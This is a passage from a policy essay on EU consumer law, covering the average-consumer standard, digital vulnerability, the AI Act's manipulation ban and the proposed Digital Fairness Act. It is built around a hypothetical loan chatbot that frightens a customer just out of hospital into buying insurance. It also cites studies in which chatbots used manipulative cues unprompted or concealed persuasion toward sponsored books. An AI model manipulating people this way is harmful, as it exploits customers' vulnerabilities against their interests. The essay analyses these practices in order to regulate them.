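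*Summary input from The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets* (2025) asks the European Commission to redefine the average consumer, starting from research showing that people are boundedly rational. *Netherlands*, the law firm Bird & Bird's summary of the authority's position, quotes draft wording that describes consumers as having "limited time and cognitive bandwidth" and often relying on heuristics (mental shortcuts) and other psychological processes.

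Since *Compass Banca*, an authority can use evidence of cognitive bias to argue that the average consumer would have been misled. Bird & Bird report that the Dutch authority welcomes this but considers it insufficient. The draft wording would make limited attention the starting assumption, so a lender that let customers accept a loan and an insurance policy with one button could not begin by assuming that they had read both contracts. The authority would presumably still have to show that the button materially distorted their behaviour.

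The European consumer organisation BEUC goes further in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025). It wants a definition that reflects "the potential vulnerability of all consumers online" and that can change over time. Its main reason is that online businesses control everything a customer sees while choosing, and can keep testing and adjusting it with tracking data. BEUC adds that other EU laws already recognise temporary vulnerability. The rules on political advertising, for example, mention advertisements timed for when people will be sensitive to a particular message. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also supported a new definition in its *Digital Fairness Act Consultation submission* (2025).

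A realistic definition of the average consumer would help most against tricks that work on nearly everyone. Most people sometimes skim a summary and press the only button beneath it, and many would find a premium less daunting when it is stated as a cost per day. A judge who imagines a careful reader may miss both effects.

Critics think the present standard can already do this. Osborne Clarke's *EU Digital Fairness Act unpacked* (2025) warns that a new benchmark could leave traders unsure which standard applies, and that recent reforms have had little time to work. Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026), in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, also see no need for a fundamental revision, though they would write the Court's recent case law into the recitals of a new act. Apple, TikTok, Temu and other companies gave their project support or input. Both sides want judges to consider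 how people really decide. They differ mainly on whether legislators should settle the point once or authorities should prove it in each case.

Making the average consumer more realistic does much less to account for differences between people. All the loan chatbot's customers have limited time, but the remarks about a hospital stay influence one of them because of something most of the others do not share. Even a judge with an accurate picture of the typical consumer would approve each of the 50 messages in the earlier example, because each misleads only a few people. To reject a message, the judge would have to imagine one of those few people instead, and traders would then have to write every advertisement for the most susceptible consumers.

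Both organisations propose measures to deal with tailoring in addition to the definition. ACM (2025) suggested that large firms might have to switch personalisation off by default, explain it in a standard way, or let people refuse it with one click. It also asked for separate protection for children, older people, impulsive buyers and "whales", the gaming industry's name for its heaviest spenders. BEUC wants businesses to switch off personalised offers by default and lawmakers to consider banning personalised advertising.

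### Digital vulnerability

The idea that everyone is potentially vulnerable online comes from the broader theory of digital vulnerability. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) argue in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* that the law is wrong to treat vulnerable consumers as an exception. In their view, profiling and interface design create a general susceptibility, whatever a person's traits.

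The theory depends on a distinction between dispositional and occurrent vulnerability. People are dispositionally vulnerable when the conditions for harm are in place, even if nothing has happened yet. Their vulnerability becomes occurrent when it manifests. A customer is dispositionally vulnerable if a lender holds a persuasion profile of them, even if the lender never opens it. The vulnerability becomes occurrent if the lender's chatbot uses the profile to frighten the customer into buying a policy.

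Helberger and colleagues describe digital vulnerability as architectural, relational and data-driven. It is architectural because a website or app can collect data on its users, change at any moment, and look different to each of them. Traders can therefore run A/B tests continuously, and the researchers see the weaknesses these tests reveal as a product of such systems rather than an accident.

Digital vulnerability is relational because it grows as a customer keeps dealing with the same company. The company can learn more from each visit, while the customer gets used to the service and finds it harder to leave. The customer may also come to trust the company. Software that learns what makes people trust a service can increase their trust without making the service more trustworthy. For example, users give health apps intimate information in the hope of getting better help, and a company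 that earns money from those users can use the same information to sell them things.

The data-driven part concerns privacy. A lack of privacy provides the data for finding out how to influence someone, though it does not in itself make them vulnerable. Helberger and colleagues give the example of the mobile game Pokémon Go, in which players collect virtual eggs and can pay for incubators to hatch them. The developer, Niantic, can change which creatures the eggs contain and see how this affects incubator sales. It can then announce a short event with the most popular creatures and a bulk discount on incubators.

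This account has an advantage over the vulnerable-group test. The customer just out of hospital would not have to belong to a "clearly identifiable group", or accept a label such as "credulous", before a court considered the chatbot's conduct. The account also gives regulators a reason to ask, before a company has used a persuasion profile on anybody, whether it should be building such profiles at all.

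Goanta objects in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability* (March 2026) that "if anyone is vulnerable online, that means nobody is vulnerable". Busch and colleagues similarly warn that calling all consumers vulnerable would make the concept legally irrelevant. The present test gives some people more protection than others, which is impossible if everyone qualifies as vulnerable. An authority that can investigate only ten companies a year also needs a way to choose them, and treating all consumers as vulnerable doesn't give it one.

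Helberger and colleagues anticipate this objection. They recognise that vulnerability varies between people and over time. A person who understands the technology may run little risk of being misled, while a more naive user runs a high risk. One customer may respond to news of what friends have bought, and another to a brightly coloured button. This is a good answer to the logical objection, since doctors have reason to vaccinate older people first even though everyone can catch influenza. But if vulnerability comes in degrees, a judge has to find out how vulnerable a particular customer was to a particular message, and the theory offers no way to measure that.

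The experiments on tailoring support some parts of the theory better than others. Personal data added little to a chatbot's persuasiveness, so persuasion profiles may be weaker than the theory suggests, at least when researchers build them from a few facts. Control of the interface looks more powerful, judging by the chatbot that steered readers to sponsored books. In the study of relationship advice, repeated use mattered most, which fits the idea that vulnerability can grow over time.

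Some scholars accept the insight but would not classify everyone as a "vulnerable consumer". Busch and colleagues want judges to consider the pressures of digital markets when applying the average-consumer test, and want additional rules for groups such as minors. Ferretti (2025), in *The Consumer Image under EU law*, finds the more radical redefinitions overly complex and politically questionable, and would instead interpret the existing average consumer as boundedly rational and dispositionally vulnerable. These compromises would be easier to adopt, but judges would still use one imagined person with one set of weaknesses.

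A more recent policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026) argues that rules about individual decisions cannot by themselves deal with practices that wear people down over time. It proposes widening the UCPD's definition of a commercial practice to include "digital commercial practices". This would change the conduct that courts examine more than their picture of the average consumer.

### Duties that vary from person to person

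The law could also replace the shared standard with rules fitted to each individual. *Personalizing Negligence Law* (Ben-Shahar and Porat, 2016) proposes this for accidents. In negligence cases, courts ask whether someone who caused harm was as careful as a "reasonable person" would have been. The paper argues that courts should instead tailor the required care to how likely that person is to create risks and how well they can reduce them.

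Their later book, *Personalized Law*, extends the idea to other areas of law. A passage quoted on Oxford Law Blogs replaces the reasonable person with a "reasonable you", whose duties depend on individual circumstances, skill and risks. In a talk about the book, Ben-Shahar said that skilled doctors would owe their patients more care, criminal fines would rise with income, and vulnerable consumers would receive stronger protection. In consumer law, a trader's duty could therefore depend on the customer as well as on the trader.

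In the loan-insurance chatbot example, a customer who used to sell insurance might be entitled only to the premium and a list of exclusions. The customer typing in a hurry might be entitled to see the policy on a separate screen. For the customer just out of hospital, the law might require the lender to wait a week before selling the policy and to keep the illness out of its pitch.

Such a rule could be better than a uniform one. Suppose, for example, that buying the policy by mistake costs a customer €200, and that a week's wait halves the chance of this mistake but costs €5 per customer in delay and administration. Of 1,000 customers, 70 are at high risk of making the mistake.

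| Customers | Chance of a mistaken purchase | Expected saving from the wait | Cost of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 930 at low risk | 2% | €2 | €5 |
| 70 at high risk | 30% | €30 | €5 |
| Average of all 1,000 | about 4% | about €4 | €5 |

A regulator choosing one rule for everybody would decide against the wait, because it saves an average of €4 per person and costs €5. The 70 people at high risk would go without a protection worth €25 to each of them after costs. If the law required the wait only for them, they would gain €1,750 in total and nobody else would pay for it.

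Ben-Shahar asks whether such rules would destroy equality under the law. Two people could buy the same policy after the same conversation, and only one would have a claim against the lender. A supporter can reply that a uniform rule also has unequal results, since it leaves some customers at fifteen times the risk of others. In practice, lenders might avoid customers who cost more to protect, or charge them for the protection. Some customers might also exaggerate their weaknesses to get better terms.

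### Goanta's four objections

Goanta argues that EU proposals on vulnerability are also moving towards more personalised law. If vulnerability depends on how a platform personalises what each person sees, the law may have to assess it one person at a time. Goanta does not think personalised law is new or always wrong. Roman law used good faith to correct unfair results in particular cases without rewriting the general rules. But tailoring law to individuals can make it less certain as well as more precise.

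The first objection, raised by Goanta, is that attention to individual weaknesses could displace rules that protect children, people with addictions and people with few digital skills as groups. These groups will always need extra protection. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by keeping the group rules as a minimum and using individual assessment only to add protection. Children would then not have to prove that they were personally susceptible. However, keeping both systems would cost more, and politicians might treat individual assessment as a reason to neglect the group rules.

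The second problem is legal certainty. If duties depend on opaque assessments of individuals, neither businesses nor consumers can tell what protection the law requires. Goanta expects lower courts in different member states to reach different answers, as they already do about the average consumer. This is less of a problem for a trader whose software can already write a different pitch for every customer, because the same software could look up the duty owed to each one. That would work only if a regulator published the assessment method and the duty was clear before the sale. It would do little for customers, who could no longer learn their rights from a friend's experience or a newspaper article.

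Third, Goanta argues that nobody can predict people's susceptibility or future behaviour accurately enough to justify legal consequences for individuals. How much this matters depends on how often the predictions are wrong. Suppose a system identifies 49 of the 70 customers at high risk but wrongly flags 93 of the other 930. The week's wait would still produce a net gain of €946. If the system identified only 35 of the 70 and wrongly flagged 279 of the others, the gain would fall to €38.

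Even the better system would misclassify many people. About two-thirds of the customers it flagged would be at low risk, and 21 people at high risk would get no wait. A regulator might accept those errors in deciding where to send inspectors, but a court would find it much harder to tell one of the 21 that they had no claim because the system had misclassified them.

The fourth objection is that a focus on interfaces and platforms neglects the people who use them to sell. Goanta calls this narrower view "technopragmatism". Influencers fail to disclose that companies are paying them, and their followers buy partly out of emotional attachment. Others lie or commit fraud. This is a fair criticism of reforms that deal mainly with buttons and page layouts. It applies less to a sales chatbot, which both provides the interface and does the selling, so a rule about its design also governs what it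 tells the customer.

Goanta prefers to start from *Compass Banca*, which Goanta reads as lowering the diligence expected of the average consumer. That reading is more optimistic than Hinrichs and De Hert's, and it does not settle how to protect someone with a weakness most people do not share.

### The profile the law would need

Someone has to identify the 70 customers before they can be given a week's wait. CCIA's *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), a technology trade association's account of a discussion it held in Brussels, warns that this would require companies to collect or infer more about people's circumstances, possibly including their health. That would be hard to reconcile with data minimisation, the principle in EU data protection law that organisations should not process more personal data than they need. Osborne Clarke doubts that traders could reliably detect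 temporary vulnerabilities without raising privacy problems.

This objection is serious, even though technology companies stand to benefit from it and some traders already hold detailed profiles. It is especially serious for anyone who accepts the theory of digital vulnerability, in which a lack of privacy is part of what makes people vulnerable. A lender legally required to identify anxious customers would end up with a list of them. If a public authority kept the list instead, it would hold a record of the psychological weaknesses of a large part of the population.

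One reply is to judge traders by the information their systems already use, which would require no new profile. If a customer told a lender's chatbot about a hospital stay, the lender could not defend a frightening sales pitch by arguing that the average borrower would have stayed calm. If the lender's software had marked the customer as likely to act on deadlines, a court could judge a deadline in the pitch by its likely effect on such a person. A trader that knew nothing about its customers would face only the ordinary test.

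The American tort rule that the FTC cited in 1983 already takes account of what a speaker knows about the recipient's peculiarities. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would similarly apply some limits on personalised advertising and pricing only if the trader "knows with reasonable certainty" that a consumer belongs to a protected category. Traders would not have to process additional data to find out, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

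This approach also makes inaccurate profiling less of a problem, because the court would consider the profile the trader acted on, not what the customer was really like. If the software wrongly marked a confident customer as anxious and sent them a message designed to frighten anxious people, the trader could not use that mistake as a defence.

It is hard to decide what counts as the trader's information. A sentence in the conversation or a recorded score is easy to find, but software can also use raw data to choose the message most likely to sell, without labelling anyone as anxious. If only labels counted, traders would have a reason to stop producing them. If the law also counted everything a trader could have worked out from its data, traders would have to search that data for consumers' weaknesses, which brings back the privacy problem.

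A court could instead ask which facts changed the message. An investigator could delete the hospital stay from the conversation and rerun the chatbot several times. If the remarks about families left with debts usually disappeared, the chatbot had probably used the hospital stay to choose them. But a chatbot might also use that fact to warn the customer that the policy excludes existing conditions. A court would therefore still have to judge whether the trader's use of the fact made the message more helpful or more manipulative.

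## Rules that judge the trader's conduct

A court still has to decide how a customer would react to a message, whether it imagines a more realistic consumer or uses the trader's profile of the customer. Lawmakers can avoid some of those decisions by prohibiting certain practices by traders. The UCPD already does this in Annex I, its list of practices that are always unfair. The EU's AI Act and the proposed Digital Fairness Act apply the same idea to manipulation and to the use of personal data, but several of their rules still depend on how people react.

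### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited some manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all be met for the ban in Article 5(1)(a) to apply. Somebody must supply or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The objective or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour. The practice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

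Material distortion means much the same here as in the UCPD, but Article 5 refers to the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons", so a regulator could bring a case about a single customer without treating that customer as a group. The regulator would still face the problem of showing what the customer would have done otherwise.

The words "objective or effect" sometimes avoid this problem. If a lender instructs its chatbot to frighten anxious customers into buying insurance, those instructions are evidence of the lender's objective, and the regulator does not have to show that the tactic worked on anyone.

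The word "purposefully" is hard to apply when software discovers a manipulative pitch by itself. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. That reading would probably cover A/B testing software that learns to send frightening messages because they sell. It is less clear whether it would cover a chatbot with an ordinary sales target that occasionally uses fear. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes used manipulative cues without being instructed to.

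Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the developer of a general-purpose chatbot should take "effective and verifiable measures" against manipulation it can reasonably foresee, and exclude prohibited uses in its terms. The lender should not bypass those safeguards. Research before a product's release is exempt, but testing in real-world conditions is not, so a lender could not excuse sending frightening messages to real customers by calling it an experiment.

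Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities. Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says the ban covers only vulnerabilities related to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A recent hospital stay does not qualify unless the illness amounts to a disability. A borrower who has just lost a job has a better argument for protection, although the Act's recital 29 gives extreme poverty as an example, which suggests the hardship must be more severe than a recent job loss.

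The requirement of significant harm is probably the largest obstacle to applying Article 5 to the loan chatbot. Recital 29 includes harm to people's financial interests, but €200 spent on unnecessary insurance looks too small. A regulator might try adding up the losses, since Article 5(1)(a) mentions significant harm to a "group of persons". If the lender misled 300 customers, they would lose €60,000 in total. This argument would be harder to make under Article 5(1)(b), which mentions only harm to the person or to another person. However, the European Commission points out that a practice the AI Act does not prohibit may still be unlawful under other EU law, including consumer law.

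### What the Digital Fairness Act would keep and change

The Digital Fairness Act would apply to a frightening sales pitch whether a person or an AI system wrote it. It would replace the UCPD with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state instead of through 27 sets of national rules. The Commission writes in its explanatory memorandum that the regulation would keep the UCPD's general clause, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the Annex I list, with the same level of protection.

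The proposal also seems to keep the average-consumer standard. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog singles out two changes to Article 5 of the proposal, and neither concerns the average consumer. The first recommendation in BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) was a new definition of the average consumer. The day before the Commission published the proposal, BEUC nevertheless supported it in a press release, *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026).

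One change to Article 5 concerns vulnerability. The UCPD currently refers to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Article 5(3) would instead refer to disability, age, credulity or any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement, a phrase borrowed from the rules on aggressive practices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the change because it recognises that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category.

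The new wording fits the customer just out of hospital, but it may not help people with milder troubles. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, lists exhaustion, loneliness, emotional distress and financial pressure among the states that can change how someone responds to commercial pressure. An exhausted customer might struggle to persuade a judge that exhaustion is a grave enough circumstance. Unless lawmakers also change the rest of the vulnerable-group test, the judge would still have to imagine the average member of a clearly identifiable group.

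The other change, in Article 5(4)(c), would make any breach of the Act's new digital fairness rules automatically unfair. An authority that proved a breach would not also have to show that the practice distorted the average consumer's behaviour. How much this helps depends on what each new rule requires the authority to prove.

### New rules on interfaces, advertising and prices

Article 10 would prohibit any trader from designing or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the UCPD or the GDPR already covers.

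Sibony and colleagues classify Article 10 as an outright ban, but a judge would still have to decide which consumers an interface is likely to manipulate. If the lender argued that most people would have noticed that the insurance was optional, the judge might well use the average consumer as the test.

A new blacklist in Annex I avoids that question. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), welcomes its ban on ten designs, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Existing law often prohibits such designs, but authorities have had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments, and the designs have kept spreading. The Commission could add to the blacklist without new legislation. Sibony and colleagues would let the Commission update all of Annex I, including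 the practices that also happen offline.

Article 12 would ban advertising targeted through profiling when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or when the trader uses special categories of data, which under the GDPR include data about health, religion and sexual orientation. In the second case, the authority would not have to show any effect on the consumer.

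Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. By contrast, the FTC's proposal is mainly about sellers disclosing how they set such prices.

Under both articles, traders would not have to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. This addresses the privacy concern that participants raised at CCIA's discussion in Brussels.

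The condition of reasonable certainty also favours traders who work with probabilities. In the example of the 50 messages, a system that guesses each customer's weakness correctly 30% of the time misleads 300 people out of 1,000, but the trader is not reasonably certain about any one of them. A trader could also charge more to everyone with a 60% chance of being vulnerable and then argue that 60% is not reasonable certainty, even though most of the customers who paid more would be vulnerable.

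### The wider ban that the Commission dropped

The Commission's impact assessment favoured a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities more generally. Article 12 contains no such ban, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, although the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act Proposal* page still lists "unfair personalisation targeting their vulnerabilities" among the problems the Act addresses. A lender would not breach Article 12 by aiming insurance advertisements at people whose spending suggests they are short of money, because financial data are not a special category. An authority would have to rely on a more general rule to stop it.

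Industry groups had opposed a wider ban. IAB Europe, which represents online advertisers, argued that companies would need sensitive data about people's health or finances to detect vulnerable states, and could not lawfully process such data without explicit consent. It concluded that a wider ban would in effect prohibit personalised advertising. CIPL (2026), an information-policy think tank, warned that rules based on categories of vulnerability would overlap with existing safeguards. FEDMA, which represents marketers, made a similar case in its *Digital Fairness Act Consultation response* (2025). It recommended that authorities use the rules on undue influence, the GDPR, and the Digital Services Act's ban on advertising based on sensitive data.

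IAB Europe's argument is weak when a trader knowingly uses a customer's distress, because the trader can comply by not using it. The argument is stronger when software finds responsive customers without labelling them. FEDMA's alternative would not cover a lender's own chatbot, because the Digital Services Act's ban applies only to online platforms.

### The loan chatbot under the proposal

The chatbot in the running example tells a customer just out of hospital about families left with debts. It gives a hurried customer a single button for both the loan and the policy. When a customer has been comparing prices, it shows the premium as a cost per day.

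| Provision | Customer just out of hospital | Hurried customer | Customer comparing prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(3), vulnerability | Illness may count as a grave misfortune | Hurry probably does not count | Does not apply |
| Article 10, interfaces | Applies if the remarks amount to manipulation through the interface | The likeliest breach | Unlikely if the chatbot also states the total |
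| Article 12, advertising | Applies if the lender targeted an advertisement by profiling with health data | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Article 13, prices | Does not apply at the standard premium | Does not apply at the standard premium | Does not apply at the standard premium |

The hospital customer's case depends on how the lender learned of the illness. If the lender chose an advertisement using a profile that recorded the illness, Article 12 would apply whether or not the customer bought anything. If the customer mentioned the illness during the conversation, the lender could argue that the chatbot was answering a remark, not using profiling to target an advertisement. The same two sentences about debts could be illegal in the first case and legal in the second, although they might frighten the customer equally in both.

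The button is easier to judge. If the customer had to search through several screens to find a loan without the policy, the blacklist's ban on complicated refusals might apply. If it did, the lender could not defend itself by showing that many customers found that loan.

The UCPD's exception for financial services would remain, so member states could still adopt stricter rules for loans and insurance, adding more protection than national law could for most products.

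The Commission would also gain the power to fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for large cross-border infringements. By comparison, Meta's GDPR fine was about 0.3% of its turnover. Three European retail associations support better enforcement, especially against sellers from outside the EU, but object that the Act would burden retailers who already comply. They cite their own 2024 study, which found existing law largely adequate against manipulative design.

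The Commission reports that more than 80% of popular shopping websites and apps contain manipulative tactics (Kitson, 2026, *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*). That fits both the retailers' view that authorities have not enforced the law and Domínguez de Olazábal's view that authorities needed clearer rules to enforce.

### Switching personalisation off by default

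Lawmakers could require traders to leave personalisation off until a customer turns it on, instead of identifying which uses of personal data are harmful. The Dutch consumer authority and BEUC have both suggested versions of this. An authority would only need to check whether the trader had used a profile without permission, so no judge would have to imagine how a consumer would react.

The Commission considered but rejected a similar rule for addictive features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it was concerned about disrupting business models and the consumer experience, so the proposal mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that off switches leave people to protect themselves, and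 fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing so tedious that people blamed the law.

A default could fail in the same way if the lender's chatbot asked for permission in every conversation until the customer gave in. The proposed blacklist might help, because it would ban repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

Even if customers rarely changed the default, it would do little to stop the chatbot from using what they tell it. The lender could not give the chatbot a spending record, but the chatbot would still read the remark about the hospital stay, because it has to read customers' remarks to answer them. Lawmakers could let it use such remarks to answer questions but not to choose a sales pitch, though the two uses often overlap. In experiments, profile data added about a twentieth to chatbots' average influence, which suggests that the default would reduce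 that influence only slightly. Its main benefit might be to keep information about people's weaknesses out of sales systems.

### Making the trader prove its case

Lawmakers could also reverse the burden of proof, a proposal DIGITALEUROPE (2025) mentions when criticising ideas from the Commission's public consultation. An authority or customer might have to show only that the trader tailored a message with personal data, and the trader would then have to prove that the practice was fair. The trader has the conversations, profiles and test results, so it can investigate much more easily than an authority or customer can.

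The effect would depend on what the trader had to prove. Suppose the lender's chatbot makes frightening remarks to 1,000 randomly chosen customers, of whom 100 buy the policy, and leaves the remarks out for another 1,000, of whom 60 buy it. Setting chance aside, at least 40 of the 100 bought because of the remarks, and more did if the remarks also put off people who would otherwise have bought. Nobody can tell which of the 100 they were. In a dispute about one customer's purchase, a customer who had to prove that the remarks caused it would probably lose, and so would a lender that had to prove they didn't.

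A trader whose tailoring was helpful would have the same difficulty, so this version of the rule could discourage all tailoring. It would be fairer to make traders prove things they can know, such as which data the system used, whether they tested its messages for misunderstandings, and what they did about the results.

Several proposals would judge the trader's conduct. BEUC wants "fairness by design" to be part of a trader's professional diligence. Osborne Clarke explains that businesses would then have to assess risks while designing a product, particularly risks to vulnerable people. The DSA Observatory would have the rules state explicitly that exploiting digital vulnerability breaches professional diligence. DIGITALEUROPE objects that a blanket duty of fairness by design would be vague and disrupt settled law. This objection is reasonable for a general duty to be fair, but much less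 so for a duty to run particular tests and keep records of them.

### Keeping records of what each person saw

A reversed burden of proof would work better if traders also had to keep each message, since the customer may remember it badly and the trader might otherwise delete it. For a chatbot, a useful record would contain the conversation, the model's instructions, any profile data it received, the model version, and whether the customer bought or later cancelled. The Commission's summary of its proposal includes neither a reversed burden nor a duty to keep these records.

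The conversations would be easy to store, since one of 5,000 words takes up about 30 kilobytes and a million of them would fit on an ordinary phone. Preserving the model would be harder. If the lender rents it from another company that later withdraws it, an investigator could read the old conversations but could not rerun them with the hospital stay removed to see whether the pitch changed.

The larger harm is to privacy, because the records would contain whatever people had told the chatbot about their health, debts and families. Lawmakers could limit this by setting a short retention period and forbidding the trader to use the records for sales. But the period would have to be long enough for customers to discover a problem, and someone with an unnecessary insurance policy may not notice until they make a claim years later.

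The AI Act requires risk management, transparency and human oversight for high-risk uses of AI. The European Commission's examples of such uses include credit scoring and risk assessment for health and life insurance. A model used to decide whether a customer gets a loan would therefore face closer scrutiny than a chatbot that only persuades the customer to buy insurance.

### When conduct rules catch helpful messages

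The rules that depend least on consumers' reactions are also the most likely to prohibit something useful. Under Article 12, an insurer could not use health data to target an advertisement for a policy designed for people with diabetes, even if ordinary policies excluded them. A broader ban on using health information in sales conversations would stop the loan chatbot from frightening the customer who had just left hospital, but it might also stop the chatbot from recommending a different policy that covered the illness.

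Lawmakers could exempt helpful messages, but then someone would have to decide which messages help which people. That is why several of the rules still refer to effects. The AI Act requires significant harm, Article 10 refers to interfaces likely to manipulate consumers, and Article 13 covers only prices likely to cause harm. Each rule leaves helpful tailoring alone but leads to disputes about how people would react.

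A blacklist avoids this tradeoff when the conduct has almost no honest use, as with a fake countdown. But remarks about families left with debts are true, and may be exactly what a parent should consider before refusing insurance. A narrower rule could ban traders from instructing a chatbot to use fear, or from rewarding it for sales that customers later cancel. An authority could check for both by reading the instructions and training records, without deciding how any customer reacted. However, the rule would not cover a chatbot that was given only a sales target and learned from its results that fear worked.

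## Measuring influence on individuals

An authority would have to look at a loan chatbot's effect on customers to detect that it had learned by itself to use fear. An ordinary trial would show only the average effect. Several other study designs reveal more about particular people, but each needs information that may be hard to get.

### Recruiting susceptible people

Suppose a sales pitch raises 2% of people's interest in a policy by 10 points on a 100-point scale and has no effect on anyone else. Researchers plan a trial in which one group receives the pitch and an equally large group does not. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

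n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here δ is the average effect they want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, say 25 points. The usual 5% significance level gives z₁ = 1.96, and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists) gives z₂ = 0.84. With these values, n is about 9,800 divided by δ².

If everyone in the trial belongs to the susceptible 2%, δ is 10 and each group needs about 100 people. If the researchers recruit from the whole population, δ is only 0.2 and each group needs about 245,000. The trial has to be 2,500 times larger because the average effect is 50 times smaller and the formula squares it.

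Asking for people's opinions beforehand would reduce the number of participants needed. If first and final ratings had a correlation of 0.9, the researchers would need about 47,000 people per group. Two groups of that size would still include more people than the 76,977 in the three experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

The small trial works only if someone knows in advance who the 2% are. Even a rough guess is useful, as the next table shows.

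| Share of recruits who are susceptible | Average effect in the trial | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | about 100 |
| 50% | 5 points | about 390 |
| 20% | 2 points | about 2,500 |
| 10% | 1 point | about 9,800 |
| 2% (no screening) | 0.2 points | about 245,000 |

Psychological questionnaires are an obvious way to screen people. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people with a high "need for cognition" (roughly, people who enjoy thinking hard) were best at resisting an AI system's arguments. But a general trait is unlikely to pick out one person in 50, and it would miss someone who is usually sceptical but has just come out of hospital. Researchers could instead recruit people by their circumstances, if they already suspected which ones mattered.

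Better screening also makes the trial harder to justify, because researchers would be deliberately choosing people the pitch is likely to harm. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes small in their manipulation study for ethical reasons. Testing a protection would be less troubling. If a trader already uses the pitch, researchers could randomly give some of its vulnerable customers a plain version and compare them with those who still get the original. Nobody would be worse off than before, but the trader would have to cooperate.

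### Searching for susceptible subgroups

Researchers who don't know who is susceptible can test a broad sample and estimate the average effect for each subgroup, such as older people or people in debt. They then have to check whether the effects differ between subgroups. Detecting a difference in effect between two equal halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

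Salvi and colleagues' experiment on sponsored books tested each version of its chatbot with five AI models, with roughly 80 people per model. When the chatbot tried to conceal its persuasion, the share who chose a sponsored book ranged from 28.7% for one model to 50.6% for another, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Subgroups of 80 customers would give equally imprecise results.

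Researchers can safely define subgroups only by what they recorded before trying to influence participants, because the attempt may change later answers. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension choices, examined whether GPT-4o's advice worked differently for men and women, for people who gave it the most weight, and for people who found the task realistic. None of these differences was significant. Participants answered the questions about weight and realism after revising their choices, so the advice could have affected their answers.

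Searching through many subgroups also produces false findings. If a pitch affects nobody and researchers test it in 20 separate subgroups at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one subgroup will appear to be affected. A trader could search the same data for a subgroup that seemed to benefit.

Researchers can guard against chance findings by naming a few subgroups in advance, or by searching one half of the data and testing what they find on the other half. They can also require stronger evidence for each subgroup. With 20 subgroups, a standard correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.25%, which nearly doubles the number of people needed in each one.

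### Testing the same person repeatedly

Doctors sometimes alternate a drug and a placebo in a single patient to see whether the drug helps that patient. Researchers could similarly give one person many conversations with a chatbot and randomly make half of them persuasive. The sample-size formula still applies, with conversations in place of people. If the person's answers varied by about 10 points between conversations for unrelated reasons, the researchers would need about 16 conversations of each kind to detect a 10-point effect.

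The result would be the average effect on that one person, which is as close as an experiment can come to measuring an individual effect. But the method only works if each conversation leaves the person much as they were before, and people may learn from earlier ones.

Jones and colleagues tested this by having people discuss five reasoning questions in sequence with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted a consistently helpful adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Earlier conversations therefore made people more discerning only if they learned how good the advice had been. Insurance customers rarely find out so quickly, so they may respond more consistently. However, someone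 who has bought a policy cannot make that decision afresh 31 more times.

Some changes cannot be undone, such as telling participants that a chatbot can read their heart rate. In the virtual-reality study by Wei and colleagues, people at first found the chatbot much more persuasive when it had this ability, but the gap shrank to 0.33 points after the researchers disclosed the ability halfway through. The researchers could not tell whether the disclosure had caused the drop, because participants might also have grown tired or used to the chatbot.

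Each participant in that study had only one conversation under each condition. Comparing people with themselves made the average more precise, but one pair of conversations is weak evidence about any one person, because individual answers are noisy. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four AI models side by side, then rated and ranked them. The model a person rated highest was also their top-ranked model only 69% of the time.

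### Reporting the worst-affected people

Developers could report the result for the worst-affected group next to the average. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) does something similar for simulated users in a suicidal crisis, reporting the share of conversations with at least five warning signs of harm for each combination of user and chatbot. This share ranged from 30% to 100% for companion apps. General-purpose chatbots averaged 6.8 warning signs per conversation with an elderly widow and 2.5 with a young man.

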